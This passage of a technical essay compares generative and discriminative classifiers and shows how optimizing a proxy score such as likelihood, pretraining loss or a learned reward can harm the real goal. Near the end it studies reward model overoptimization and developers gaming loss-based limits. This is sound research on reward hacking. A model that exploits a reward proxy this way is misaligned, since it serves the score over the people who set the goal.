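Bouchard and Celeux (2006), in *Selection of generative models in classification*, propose the Bayesian entropy criterion (BEC), a fast alternative to cross-validation for choosing a generative model as a classifier. An earlier working paper, *Choosing a model in a Classification purpose*, derives it from the supervised marginal likelihood. The logarithm of that score is the log marginal likelihood of attributes and classes together, less that of the attributes alone. Bouchard and Celeux approximate each part by BIC.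 The same model appears in both, so the two penalties are equal and cancel, leaving

BEC = highest LL − highest log-likelihood of the attributes alone

Each term uses its own best parameters. The learner fits the first term's parameters to the labeled data in the ordinary way. Finding the second term's parameters requires an iterative algorithm, because the learner has to fit the model as if the classes were unknown.

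BEC still penalizes complexity, but without counting parameters. It equals the CLL of the fitted model minus the amount by which the model's fit to the attributes could improve if the classes were ignored. A model therefore scores lower if its flexibility helps it fit patterns that do not follow the classes. The approximation is crude, as Bouchard and Celeux acknowledge, because its error does not generally vanish as the sample grows.

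They tested BEC on models of continuous attributes. In one simulation, they drew 50 samples of 120 points from two classes in a plane. The two coordinates were correlated within each class, which neither candidate model allowed for. When the classes were close together, the model that let the coordinates have different variances had an error of 25.0%, and the model that forced the variances to be equal had an error of 26.8%. BIC chose the worse model in 76% of the samples and BEC in 2%. BIC's choices did not change when they moved the classes further apart, because the distance between classes does not affect how well either model describes the shape of each class.

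On real data, BIC made the opposite mistake to the one on soybean-large. The candidate models described each class as a mixture of round clusters, and BIC tended to choose too many. For a survey of contraceptive use with three classes, it chose the most complex model available, which had four clusters for one class and three for each of the others. Bouchard and Celeux explain that real data do not come from such mixtures, so adding clusters keeps improving the fit to the attributes, and the penalty is too weak to stop this. The fault here is in the measure of fit, and a stronger penalty would have helped.

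BEC chose one cluster per class for the same survey. That model's cross-validated error was 52.3%, slightly higher than the 52.0% for BIC's choice, while the best candidate had 50.7%. BEC did better on a diabetes data set, where it chose the same model as cross-validation, with an error of 25.7% compared with 27.0% for BIC's choice. But the working paper reports two experiments on the diabetes data that used different attributes, and it lists the same BIC and BEC values for several models in both, so at least one set of values must be wrong.

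## How much depends on sample size and on error in the model

Guo and Greiner's samples had at most 200 records, and none of Bouchard and Celeux's candidate models correctly described their contraceptive survey data. A small sample favors generative fitting, which extracts more information from each record, but an error in the model favors discriminative fitting, and adding data does not correct that error.

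Most of the results below compare methods whose structure is fixed in advance, so they are more about fitting parameters than choosing the structure.

### When the model is true

Efron (1975) compared logistic regression with normal discrimination, a generative method for numerical attributes. Normal discrimination assumes that the attributes follow a normal distribution within each class, with different means but the same variances and correlations. If this is true, the log odds of the classes are a weighted sum of the attributes, so the logistic regression model is also correct. Both methods then approach the lowest possible error, and they differ only in how many records they need to get close to it.

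The excess error of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of records. Efron divided the excess error of normal discrimination by that of logistic regression and called the ratio the efficiency of logistic regression. At an efficiency of 0.5, logistic regression needs twice as many records to do equally well. In *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, Lee and Wang reprint his figures for two equally common classes. In these figures, the distance between the class means is measured in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations.

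| Distance between class means | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Records it needs for every 100 used by normal discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 101 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 111 |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 0.786 | 127 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 156 |
| 3.5 | 4.0% | 0.486 | 206 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 292 |

Efron concludes that logistic regression is typically "between one half and two thirds as effective" as normal discrimination, which corresponds to distances of about 3 to 3.5. The loss grows with distance because fewer records lie near the boundary. Logistic regression relies mainly on those records, since a record whose class is already almost certain hardly affects CLL. Normal discrimination uses every record to estimate the means and variances.

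In percentage points, the difference is usually small. For equally common classes, Lee and Wang's large-sample formula for normal discrimination simplifies to

excess error ≈ φ(Δ/2) × (1 + Δ²/4) × n / (Δ × N)

where Δ is the distance, n the number of attributes and φ the height of the standard normal curve. With a distance of 3, five attributes and 100 records, the excess error is 0.7 percentage points for normal discrimination and 1.1 for logistic regression.

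Methods that fit only a decision boundary can lose more efficiency than logistic regression does. At a distance of 3, support vector machines have an efficiency of 0.541. But a variant that squares the penalty for cases on or near the wrong side of the boundary reaches 0.678, slightly better than logistic regression, so modeling less of the distribution does not always require more data.

### Naive Bayes settles sooner, logistic regression settles lower

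Efron assumed that the model was true. Ng and Jordan dropped that assumption and compared naive Bayes with logistic regression on the error each approaches as the sample grows and on how quickly each approaches it.

With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes. Both methods classify by a weighted sum of the attributes, and logistic regression converges to the best rule of that kind, so naive Bayes cannot do better. The proof assumes that logistic regression minimizes the number of training errors. In practice it usually maximizes conditional log likelihood (CLL), which does not guarantee the lowest error.

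Naive Bayes can get close to its own limit with far fewer records, because it estimates each table entry separately. Suppose each class has k records. The probability that a given observed frequency is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2ε²k). With n two-valued attributes and two classes there are 2n such frequencies, so

P(at least one is off by more than ε) ≤ 4n × exp(−2ε²k)

With 10 attributes, 335 records per class are enough for a 95% chance that all of naive Bayes's estimated attribute probabilities are within 0.1 of the truth. With 10,000 attributes, 680 are enough, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, n. Logistic regression has to adjust all its weights together, and the standard guarantee for it requires a number of records proportional to n. Some problems need that many, but others need fewer.

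Accurate tables are not enough for accurate decisions, however. The log odds are a sum of about n terms, so many small errors can add up to a large one. Ng and Jordan therefore need three further assumptions:

- No class is too rare, and no attribute value is too rare within a class.
- A fixed share of the attributes differ between the classes, so that the log odds also grow in proportion to n.
- Few cases have log odds near zero, where a small error would change the decision.

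If a lender has 1,000 attributes and only five are related to default, the second assumption fails. The log odds stay modest while the other 995 attributes add errors, so the result no longer guarantees that naive Bayes learns quickly. The third assumption holds when the attributes are independent within each class. Strong dependence can make the log odds vary so much that the guarantee becomes useless.

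When the assumptions hold, the learning curves can cross, with naive Bayes more accurate at first and logistic regression overtaking it once there are enough records to estimate its weights. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 public data sets, eight with numerical attributes and seven with discrete ones, averaging over 1,000 random splits into training and test records. The curves mostly followed the prediction, but in a few cases, mainly on small data sets, logistic regression never caught up. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) still draws the same practical conclusion, that naive Bayes should be more accurate only when samples are small.

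The experiments may exaggerate naive Bayes's lead on small training sets. Ng and Jordan smoothed the naive Bayes probability tables but did not shrink the logistic regression weights. When several boundaries separated the training records perfectly, they picked one at random. They acknowledge that shrinking the weights often improves logistic regression, but treat this as a change of model.

They also explain why they found a much larger advantage for generative fitting than Efron did. His version of normal discrimination estimates a correlation for every pair of attributes, which it cannot do properly with fewer records than attributes. Naive Bayes doesn't estimate correlations because it assumes the attributes are independent. The largest reduction in the data needed therefore comes from that assumption rather than from fitting the joint distribution.

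### A replication with mixed results

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, object that comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression is unfair, because only naive Bayes assumes that features are independent within each class. They repeated the experiments and added a second generative method, normal discrimination that allows correlations between features.

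| Data | Generative method | Data sets that showed the two regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Naive Bayes | 8 of 8 |
| Numerical | Normal discrimination with correlations | 6 of 8 |
| Discrete | Naive Bayes | 3 of 7 |

The four discrete data sets that did not show the pattern had only 24 to 277 usable records, which fits Ng and Jordan's explanation that logistic regression had too little data. The numerical data sets provide weaker support than it appears, because on some of them Xue and Titterington first selected attributes using all the records, including those they later used for testing, and this made the two regimes clearer. But they also left out training samples with fewer records than attributes, where naive Bayes should have its largest lead.

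Normal discrimination with correlations did worse than naive Bayes in small samples and better in large ones, so the same trade-off also appears between two generative methods that differ in flexibility.

Xue and Titterington also simulated 16 data sets with two attributes each. When the data met the assumptions of a generative method, that method was at least as good as logistic regression at every sample size, so the curves never crossed. This agrees with Efron. When the data strongly violated the assumptions, logistic regression generally did better, and there was no convincing sign that the generative methods levelled off with less data. But two attributes are too few to test Ng and Jordan's claim about speed, which concerns the difference between log n and n as the number of attributes, n, becomes large.

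They conclude that no general rule can settle the choice for real data. The choice depends on whether one trusts the model of the class given the attributes more than the model of the attributes and class together.

### Why more data may not help

One of these simulations shows what goes wrong when the model is false. Within each class, X1 and X2 are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The mean of X1 is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, while the mean of X2 is 0 in both.

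Taken alone, X2 does not differ between the classes, so naive Bayes with unlimited data gives it no weight and has an error of 15.9%. But X2 is correlated with the random variation in X1. Subtracting half of X2 from X1 removes part of that variation, and classifying by the sign of the result lowers the error to 12.4%, the best possible.

A naive Bayes model can represent this better rule, but only if its distribution for X2 is wrong. For example, its mean for X2 could be −0.5 in the first class and 0.5 in the second, which would lower the joint log-likelihood by 0.125 nats per record. The best joint fit and the best classifier are therefore different models in the same family, and more records only bring the learner closer to the best joint fit.

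Lee and Wang split excess error into three parts that make the effect of sample size clear:

excess error = error due to the finite sample + (method's limit − best in the family) + (best in the family − best possible)

Only the first part shrinks as the sample grows. In this example, the second part is 3.5 percentage points for naive Bayes and zero for logistic regression, and the third part is zero for both. By the large-sample formula, logistic regression has a finite-sample error of about 0.5 points with 100 records. It would overtake naive Bayes by the time the sample reaches about 14 records, so naive Bayes could lead only on very small samples. The finite-sample error of logistic regression grows in proportion to the number of attributes, so with more attributes naive Bayes can stay ahead on much larger samples.

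Conditional likelihood can also converge to the wrong member of a family. *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) gives an example with three two-valued attributes. In each case, one attribute chosen at random equals the class, and the other two both equal the result of a single coin toss. A classifier that follows any one attribute is therefore wrong one third of the time.

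Suppose the model can also average the predictions of the three attributes. The equal average gives each class a probability equal to the share of attributes that indicate it. Half the time, all three attributes match the class and the log-loss is zero. Otherwise two of them are wrong, the true class gets a probability of 1/3, and the log-loss is 1.58 bits. The mean log-loss is 0.79 bits, against 0.92 for a single attribute. The equal average therefore has the better CLL, but it classifies by majority, so its error is 50% instead of 33%. The perfect rule, which neither family contains, is to follow the attribute that differs from the other two whenever they disagree.

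When the model family is misspecified, the KL divergence cannot fall to zero, so the bound it gives on excess error does not guarantee that this error will too.

### A lucky classifier at every sample size

In the examples so far, the learner reaches the best-fitting model, but that model classifies badly. For their main result, Grünwald and Langford construct a problem in which the best-fitting model is also the best classifier, yet MDL and Bayesian selection never settle on it.

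The learner chooses from an endless list of classifiers, c0, c1, c2 and so on. Each has its own two-valued attribute and predicts that the class equals it. To score them by likelihood, the learner assumes that a classifier is wrong with the same probability in every case. If a classifier makes a share e of errors on N training records, encoding the classes then takes N × H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e × log₂ e − (1 − e) × log₂ (1 − e)

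MDL adds the number of bits needed to name the classifier, which is about log₂ k for ck.

Suppose c0 is wrong in a random 20% of cases. For the other classifiers, 40% of cases are easy and 60% are hard. They all classify the easy cases correctly, and each guesses independently on the hard ones, so each has an error rate of 30%.

A sample of N records contains about 0.6N hard cases. The chance that one particular classifier guesses all of these correctly is 1 in 2^(0.6N). The list is endless, however, so among roughly the first 2^(0.6N) classifiers, one will probably do so. It then has no training errors at all. Leaving out smaller terms, the description lengths are:

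| Classifier | Bits to name it | Bits to encode the classes | Total | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c0 | constant | 0.722N | 0.722N | 20% |
| The lucky one | 0.6N | 0 | 0.6N | 30% |

MDL picks the classifier that predicts the sample correctly by chance. With ten times as many records, that classifier no longer predicts well, but another one further down the list happens to predict the larger sample correctly. Both total description lengths grow in proportion to N, so c0's never becomes the shorter one. Grünwald and Langford prove that the probability of a wrong choice approaches 1 as the sample grows.

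In this kind of problem, the error can be up to 16 percentage points higher than necessary. A full Bayesian classifier, which averages over all the candidates instead of picking one, can be nearly 6 points worse than c0 in a modified version of the problem. Grünwald and Langford suspect that the Bayesian classifier's true worst case is as bad as MDL's.

The cause is a seemingly small error in the model, which assumes that mistakes are equally likely in every case, although the other classifiers make them only in hard cases. If the model contained the true distribution, Bayesian selection would find it given enough data. Replacing LL with CLL would not solve the problem, because the likelihood here already concerns only the class.

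A penalty on the scale of errors does solve it. The Occam's razor bound picks the classifier with the lowest value of

training error + √[(ln(1/P(c)) + ln N) / (2N)]

where P(c) is the classifier's prior probability. The lucky classifier has no training errors, but its penalty stays near 0.46 however large the sample. The penalty for c0 shrinks toward zero, so its total approaches 0.20. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error in the list for any distribution of the data.

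*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) describes a different remedy, the "Safe Bayesian" algorithm, which raises the likelihood to a power η learned from the data. This multiplies the number of bits needed to encode the classes by η. With η = 0.5, c0 would take 0.36N bits in the example, while every other classifier would take at least about 0.41N.

### How far the result reaches

The construction needs infinitely many candidates and a prior that falls slowly along the list. If the prior falls faster, the possible loss is smaller. Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that this exact problem is unlikely to arise in practice. A Bayesian network over a fixed set of discrete variables has only finitely many structures, so the result does not show that structure selection would keep failing as the sample grows.

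The effect can still matter in finite samples. Grünwald and Langford's analysis implies that, on a finite version of the problem, Bayesian selection does worse than the Occam's razor bound when the sample size is below the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates. For the 10^53 possible trees over 36 attributes, that threshold is about 176 examples. This is only a rough guide because real trees do not make independent guesses.

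Failures can also persist in larger samples. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* reports that Grünwald and van Ommen found the same problem in 2017 in a more natural setting, linear regression. With a finite set of models, MDL eventually selects the best one, but it may choose arbitrarily bad ones even in fairly large samples. The guarantee that marginal likelihood leads to the true distribution, which Sugahara and Ueno rely on, is therefore of little use for a misspecified model with a realistic amount of data.

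### Neural networks

Neural networks can represent far more complicated distributions than naive Bayes, which should reduce the error in the model. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, however, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) kept naive Bayes and used neural networks only to supply its attributes. They trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on the internal features of frozen vision networks, which had already been trained on large collections of images. Both classifiers were used to classify the images in CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two standard collections with 10 and 100 classes.

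Naive Bayes approached its limit with fewer records in every setting, but the two regimes appeared only for networks originally trained on labeled images, not for those trained without labels. Approaching its limit sooner therefore gives naive Bayes an early lead only if that limit is also good enough.

Zheng and colleagues also extended Ng and Jordan's theory to more than two classes and to logistic regression fitted by CLL. The number of records needed is again of order log n for naive Bayes and n for logistic regression. Zheng and colleagues make similar assumptions, including that a fixed share of the features differs between any two classes.

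Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, compared classifiers built entirely from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They used nine text collections, including film reviews, news and social media posts. Their discriminative model reads a text and outputs class probabilities. One of their generative models predicts a text word by word after being given a label. To classify a text, it tries every label in turn and picks the one that makes the text most probable. This is the same calculation as in naive Bayes, without the assumption that words are independent. The other models were:

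- a model that predicts the words first and the label last
- a model that fills in masked words, including the label
- a diffusion model, which learns to restore a text after random masking.

Kasa and colleagues trained each type with 1, 6 and 12 layers, on samples ranging from 128 texts to the full collection. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,835 runs. They measured performance by a weighted F1 score, which combines the share of each class's cases that a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class.

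With little data, all the one-layer models were close to random guessing. As the samples grew, only the discriminative model kept improving, so the one-layer models did not show two regimes. With 12 layers, the word-by-word and diffusion models beat the discriminative model when data were scarce.

Kasa and colleagues relate this to capacity. A generative model has to learn both the text and the label, and a small model cannot do both well. A review may have hundreds of words but only one label, so the attribute part of LL takes up most of a small model's capacity.

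In neural networks, then, a small sample gives generative fitting the advantage only if the model is large enough to describe the attributes. All the models in this experiment were trained from scratch. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the results may not carry over to classifiers built on pretrained language models.

### When new cases differ from the training data

All the comparisons so far assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. If the distribution changes, the attribute part of LL may be useful in a way that ordinary test accuracy does not measure.

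Suppose most of the defaulters in the lender's records applied at one branch, because that branch had a careless manager. A discriminative model can predict default well from the branch alone, and once it does, the other attributes add little to CLL. When the manager leaves, the branch no longer predicts default. Such a feature is called a shortcut.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tests generative classifiers on standard benchmarks in which the test data differ from the training data. It uses diffusion models for images and word-by-word models for text. The generative classifiers consistently did better than discriminative ones on these benchmarks, without any information about which shortcuts to avoid. The paper proposes that this is because a generative model has to account for the whole input, so it also learns the features that remain reliable.

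In Bayesian networks, describing the whole input protects against shortcuts only if the class prediction also uses the reliable attributes. Naive Bayes and TAN always use every attribute to predict the class, but an unrestricted network may not. The unrestricted network for soybean-large described all 35 attributes but used only five to predict the class.

### Judging which regime applies

The number of records per attribute gives a first indication of how much a generative method can gain. Suppose logistic regression has the right form and the lowest possible error is 15.9%, as in the second row of Efron's table. The excess error of logistic regression is then about 0.27 × n/N, which is 2.7 percentage points with 10 records per attribute and 0.27 points with 100. No generative method can gain more than this excess, and any error in its model reduces the gain. With hundreds of records per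 attribute, generative fitting can gain little unless it helps with missing attributes, unlabeled records or a change in the data.

With fewer records, the answer depends on how wrong the generative model is, and the lender cannot tell that from its likelihood. The lender can get better evidence from learning curves, by training both methods on a quarter, a half and all of the training records and measuring their errors on the same separate test records. If naive Bayes has stopped improving while logistic regression is behind but still improving, more records will probably favor logistic regression. If both have stopped improving and naive Bayes is still as good, its assumptions are doing little harm to the decisions.

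The same check works for structures. If a naive Bayes model's error has leveled off, the remaining error comes from the model, and adding a few arrows may reduce it. If the error is still falling, extra arrows would divide the same records among more table rows, so the lender may gain more from collecting data or smoothing the tables.

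## Other cases where a better score gives a worse result

A learner often can't optimize its goal directly, so it optimizes a proxy, a score that usually rises and falls with the goal. Joint likelihood is one such proxy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, which became known as Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide these breakdowns into four kinds:

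- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus something else, so choosing the highest score partly selects for the something else.
- Extremal: the proxy follows the goal in ordinary cases, but optimization leads to unusual cases where it does not.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims manipulates the proxy.

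### How irrelevant variation dilutes a score

The classifier's problem is mainly regressional, because LL is CLL plus the log-likelihood of the attributes. Suppose the lender compares two structures whose differences in CLL and in the attribute part are independent and normally distributed around zero. Let r be the standard deviation of the attribute difference divided by that of the CLL difference. The chance that the structure with the higher LL also has the higher CLL is then

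1/2 + arctan(1/r) / π

This is 97% if r is 0.1, 75% if r is 1, and 53% if r is 10. In the last case, choosing by LL is hardly better than tossing a coin. On average, a fraction 1/(1 + r²) of any gain in LL is a gain in CLL, which is about 1% if r is 10.

That share is small but never negative, so under these assumptions a stronger search by LL still improves CLL on average, although dilution wastes most of the effort. In extremal and adversarial cases, however, further optimization can make the result worse.

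### Pretraining loss and the ability of language models

Companies train language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adapt it to particular uses, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text. The probability of the whole text is the product of these token probabilities, so the loss is the text's negative joint log-likelihood divided by its number of tokens.

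Every token counts equally in the average loss, whether or not it matters for a task. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token solution decides whether the solution is right. Raising that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by only ln 9 / 1,000, or about 0.002.

Lower loss has nevertheless gone with greater ability. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text, and he therefore proposes using loss to compare developers' progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the company's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct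 next token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to loss figures for 13 models tested on held-out code from OpenAI. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Thirteen models from one company can't show how much of the gain in ability came from lower loss, because many other things improved over the same years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models.

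Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

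| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Someone who chose the model with the lowest loss would pick GPT-4.5, although o1 and o3 are more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on a model's ability, but not an upper one.

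Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much of the improvement in models' capability is not reflected in their loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a linear formula that predicts capability from loss and release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation in capability scores. At a fixed loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved.

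Ivanov's data also help test for a possible case of causal Goodhart. Critics of OpenAI's figures point out that recent models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code without improving them as much at other things. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and miscellaneous data and got similar estimates from each, though these may not apply to the leading closed models.

### What happens if loss becomes a limit

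Pachocki also suggests that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A developer would then have a reason to make its loss look worse. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss on ordinary text but could be as capable as any other. This would be adversarial Goodhart, because the developer would change the measurement without changing the ability it is supposed to track.

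*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan sees a similar risk in subtler changes to training, which could avoid the limit with almost no drawback. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce behavior that departs from human intentions. If Ivanov's estimate applied to the leading models, a fixed limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

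### Better pretraining, worse fine-tuning

Longer pretraining can also improve a model before post-training but leave it worse afterward. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. OLMo-1B has about one billion parameters and published versions from different points in pretraining. It kept improving on standard benchmarks as it was trained on more text. Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned each version to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

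After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed at the level of a version trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to their parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more this noise raised its loss. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. If extra pretraining lowers a model's loss by 0.02 but raises the damage from fine-tuning by 0.03, the fine-tuned model's loss is 0.01 higher than it would have been with less pretraining.

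More pretraining improved the fine-tuned model up to a point, then made it worse, which is an example of extremal Goodhart. Gentler fine-tuning can delay that point, but it also limits how much the model can learn during fine-tuning.

The small models give cleaner evidence, because the published versions of OLMo-1B also differed in the learning rate they had reached. The effect did not appear in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may start later in larger models. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning.

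### Why the average loss can hide missing answers

When a program can check the answers to a task, a developer can have the model try many times and keep the best attempt. This method, called Best-of-N, where N is the number of attempts, works if the model assigns a reasonable probability to a good answer, even if that answer is not the most likely one.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a score for this purpose. Write P(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x in the training distribution, and Q(y | x) for the model's probability. The coverage profile is

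Cov(N) = probability that P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ≥ N

for prompts and responses drawn from the training distribution. Despite the name, lower values are better, because the profile measures how often the model gives a response less than about 1/N of its proper probability. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so a model can have a low average and still miss many responses badly.

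Suppose every question has exactly one correct answer. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 5% on every question. Model B gives it 90% on nine questions out of ten, but one in a million on the tenth. For model B, the cross-entropy per answer is

0.9 × ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.09 + 1.38 = 1.48

| Model | Cross-entropy per answer | Cov(100) | Success with one attempt | Success with 100 attempts |
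|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 0 | 5% | 99.4% |
| B | 1.48 | 0.10 | 81% | 90.0% |

Model B has better cross-entropy and is the right choice for a single attempt, but model A is better with 100 attempts because model B almost never solves the hardest tenth of the questions.

Low cross-entropy does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov(N) ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

for N of at least e. In this example, KL equals cross-entropy, so the limits for N = 100 are 0.83 for model A and 0.41 for model B. The actual values are 0 and 0.10, so the limits rank the two models the wrong way round. The limit is even less useful for long responses, because the KL divergence of a whole response generally grows with its length. In an experiment on a graph reasoning task, it grew in proportion to length while coverage stayed about the same.

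In another experiment on graph reasoning, KL divergence improved throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The two scores predicted Best-of-N success about equally well when N was small, but coverage predicted it better when N was large. Earlier studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that Best-of-N success strongly indicates how well a model will do after reinforcement learning. The link is plausible because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it.

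Chen and colleagues prove that fitting by likelihood improves coverage, and that coverage can reach a good level with less data than cross-entropy needs. Their main theorem assumes that the model family contains the true distribution. Likelihood can therefore be a good way to train a model even if it is a poor way to choose among the model's saved versions. Coverage depends on the unknown true distribution, so they propose choosing versions by a tournament that estimates a substitute for coverage.

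### Forecasts and models used to choose actions

A forecast can also be accurate on average but wrong where it affects a decision. Suppose a driver can take the motorway, which always takes 25 minutes, or drive through town, where the time depends on traffic. Four traffic levels are equally common. The driver uses a straight line to forecast the town time from the traffic level, but the actual times do not lie on a line.

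| Traffic level | Actual time through town | Least-squares forecast, 4.4 + 12.4 × level | Alternative forecast, 4 + 8 × level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 16.8 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 29.2 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 41.6 | 28 |

The least-squares line has the lowest mean squared error of any line, 58.8. But at level 2, a driver who follows its forecast takes the motorway, which is seven minutes slower than the town route. This adds an average of 1.75 minutes per trip. The alternative line has a mean squared error of 132, but a driver who follows it always takes the faster route. Its largest error is at level 3, where the forecast of 28 minutes is far too low but still above 25, so the driver takes the faster route anyway.

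*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2022) proposes training a forecasting model on the extra cost of the decisions its forecasts lead to, an approach called decision-focused learning. Like 0/1 loss, this extra cost changes only when a decision changes, so it gives an optimizer little guidance. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replace it with a smoother upper bound that can be minimized efficiently. In their shortest-path experiments, the method helped most when the true relationship was far from linear and the forecasting model was therefore wrong.

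The advantage of training a model directly for the decision can disappear when the model is correct. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2022) proved in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that ordinary forecasting can then reach good decisions with less data. This matches Efron's result that generative fitting needs less data when its model is correct.

In robotics, the forecast often comes from a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A planner uses the model to simulate many action sequences, then chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. Developers usually fit the model to maximize the likelihood of single steps.

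*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) compared the likelihood of models with the rewards obtained with them on simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Likelihood and reward were often only weakly related. Lambert and colleagues also altered a cart-pole model so that its likelihood stayed high while its reward fell sharply.

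This mismatch arises partly because the likelihood includes every recorded movement, while the planner needs accurate predictions only along the paths it might take. Lambert and colleagues therefore suggest giving more weight to data near a good path. The planner also searches for the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find actions whose results the model overestimates. Errors can also build up over many predicted steps, but the likelihood measures only one step at a time.

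### Learned reward models

Many developers train language models with a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens as this optimization becomes stronger.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model as the "gold" standard because repeated human judgments would have been expensive. It trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimized answers for the proxy and measured their gold reward.

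The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For Best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so d is 1.90 for 100 attempts and 2.43 for 1,000. They fitted the gain in gold reward with two formulas:

Best-of-N: d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

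Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss. In the Best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If the peak came at 147 attempts, for example, the gain would not disappear until about 24 million attempts. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

Larger proxy models and more comparison data gave higher gold rewards. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning did not raise the gold reward at the same distance, so the penalty acted much like stopping early. These curves measure agreement with another model rather than with people, so the best stopping point for human preferences could be different.

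Random error in the proxy could explain why the gold reward grew more slowly than the proxy reward. But if the errors were independent and normally distributed, the expected gold reward would keep rising, as CLL does in the lender's diluted score. The later fall in gold reward therefore suggests an extremal problem, in which optimization leads to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

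One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the new answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using simulated preferences and several rounds of training. Over-optimization generally decreased as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but each round brought a smaller improvement. Restarting from the original language model in each round was the most robust approach. Models started from other points often failed to recover from over-optimization in an early round.

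### When a proxy is safe to optimize

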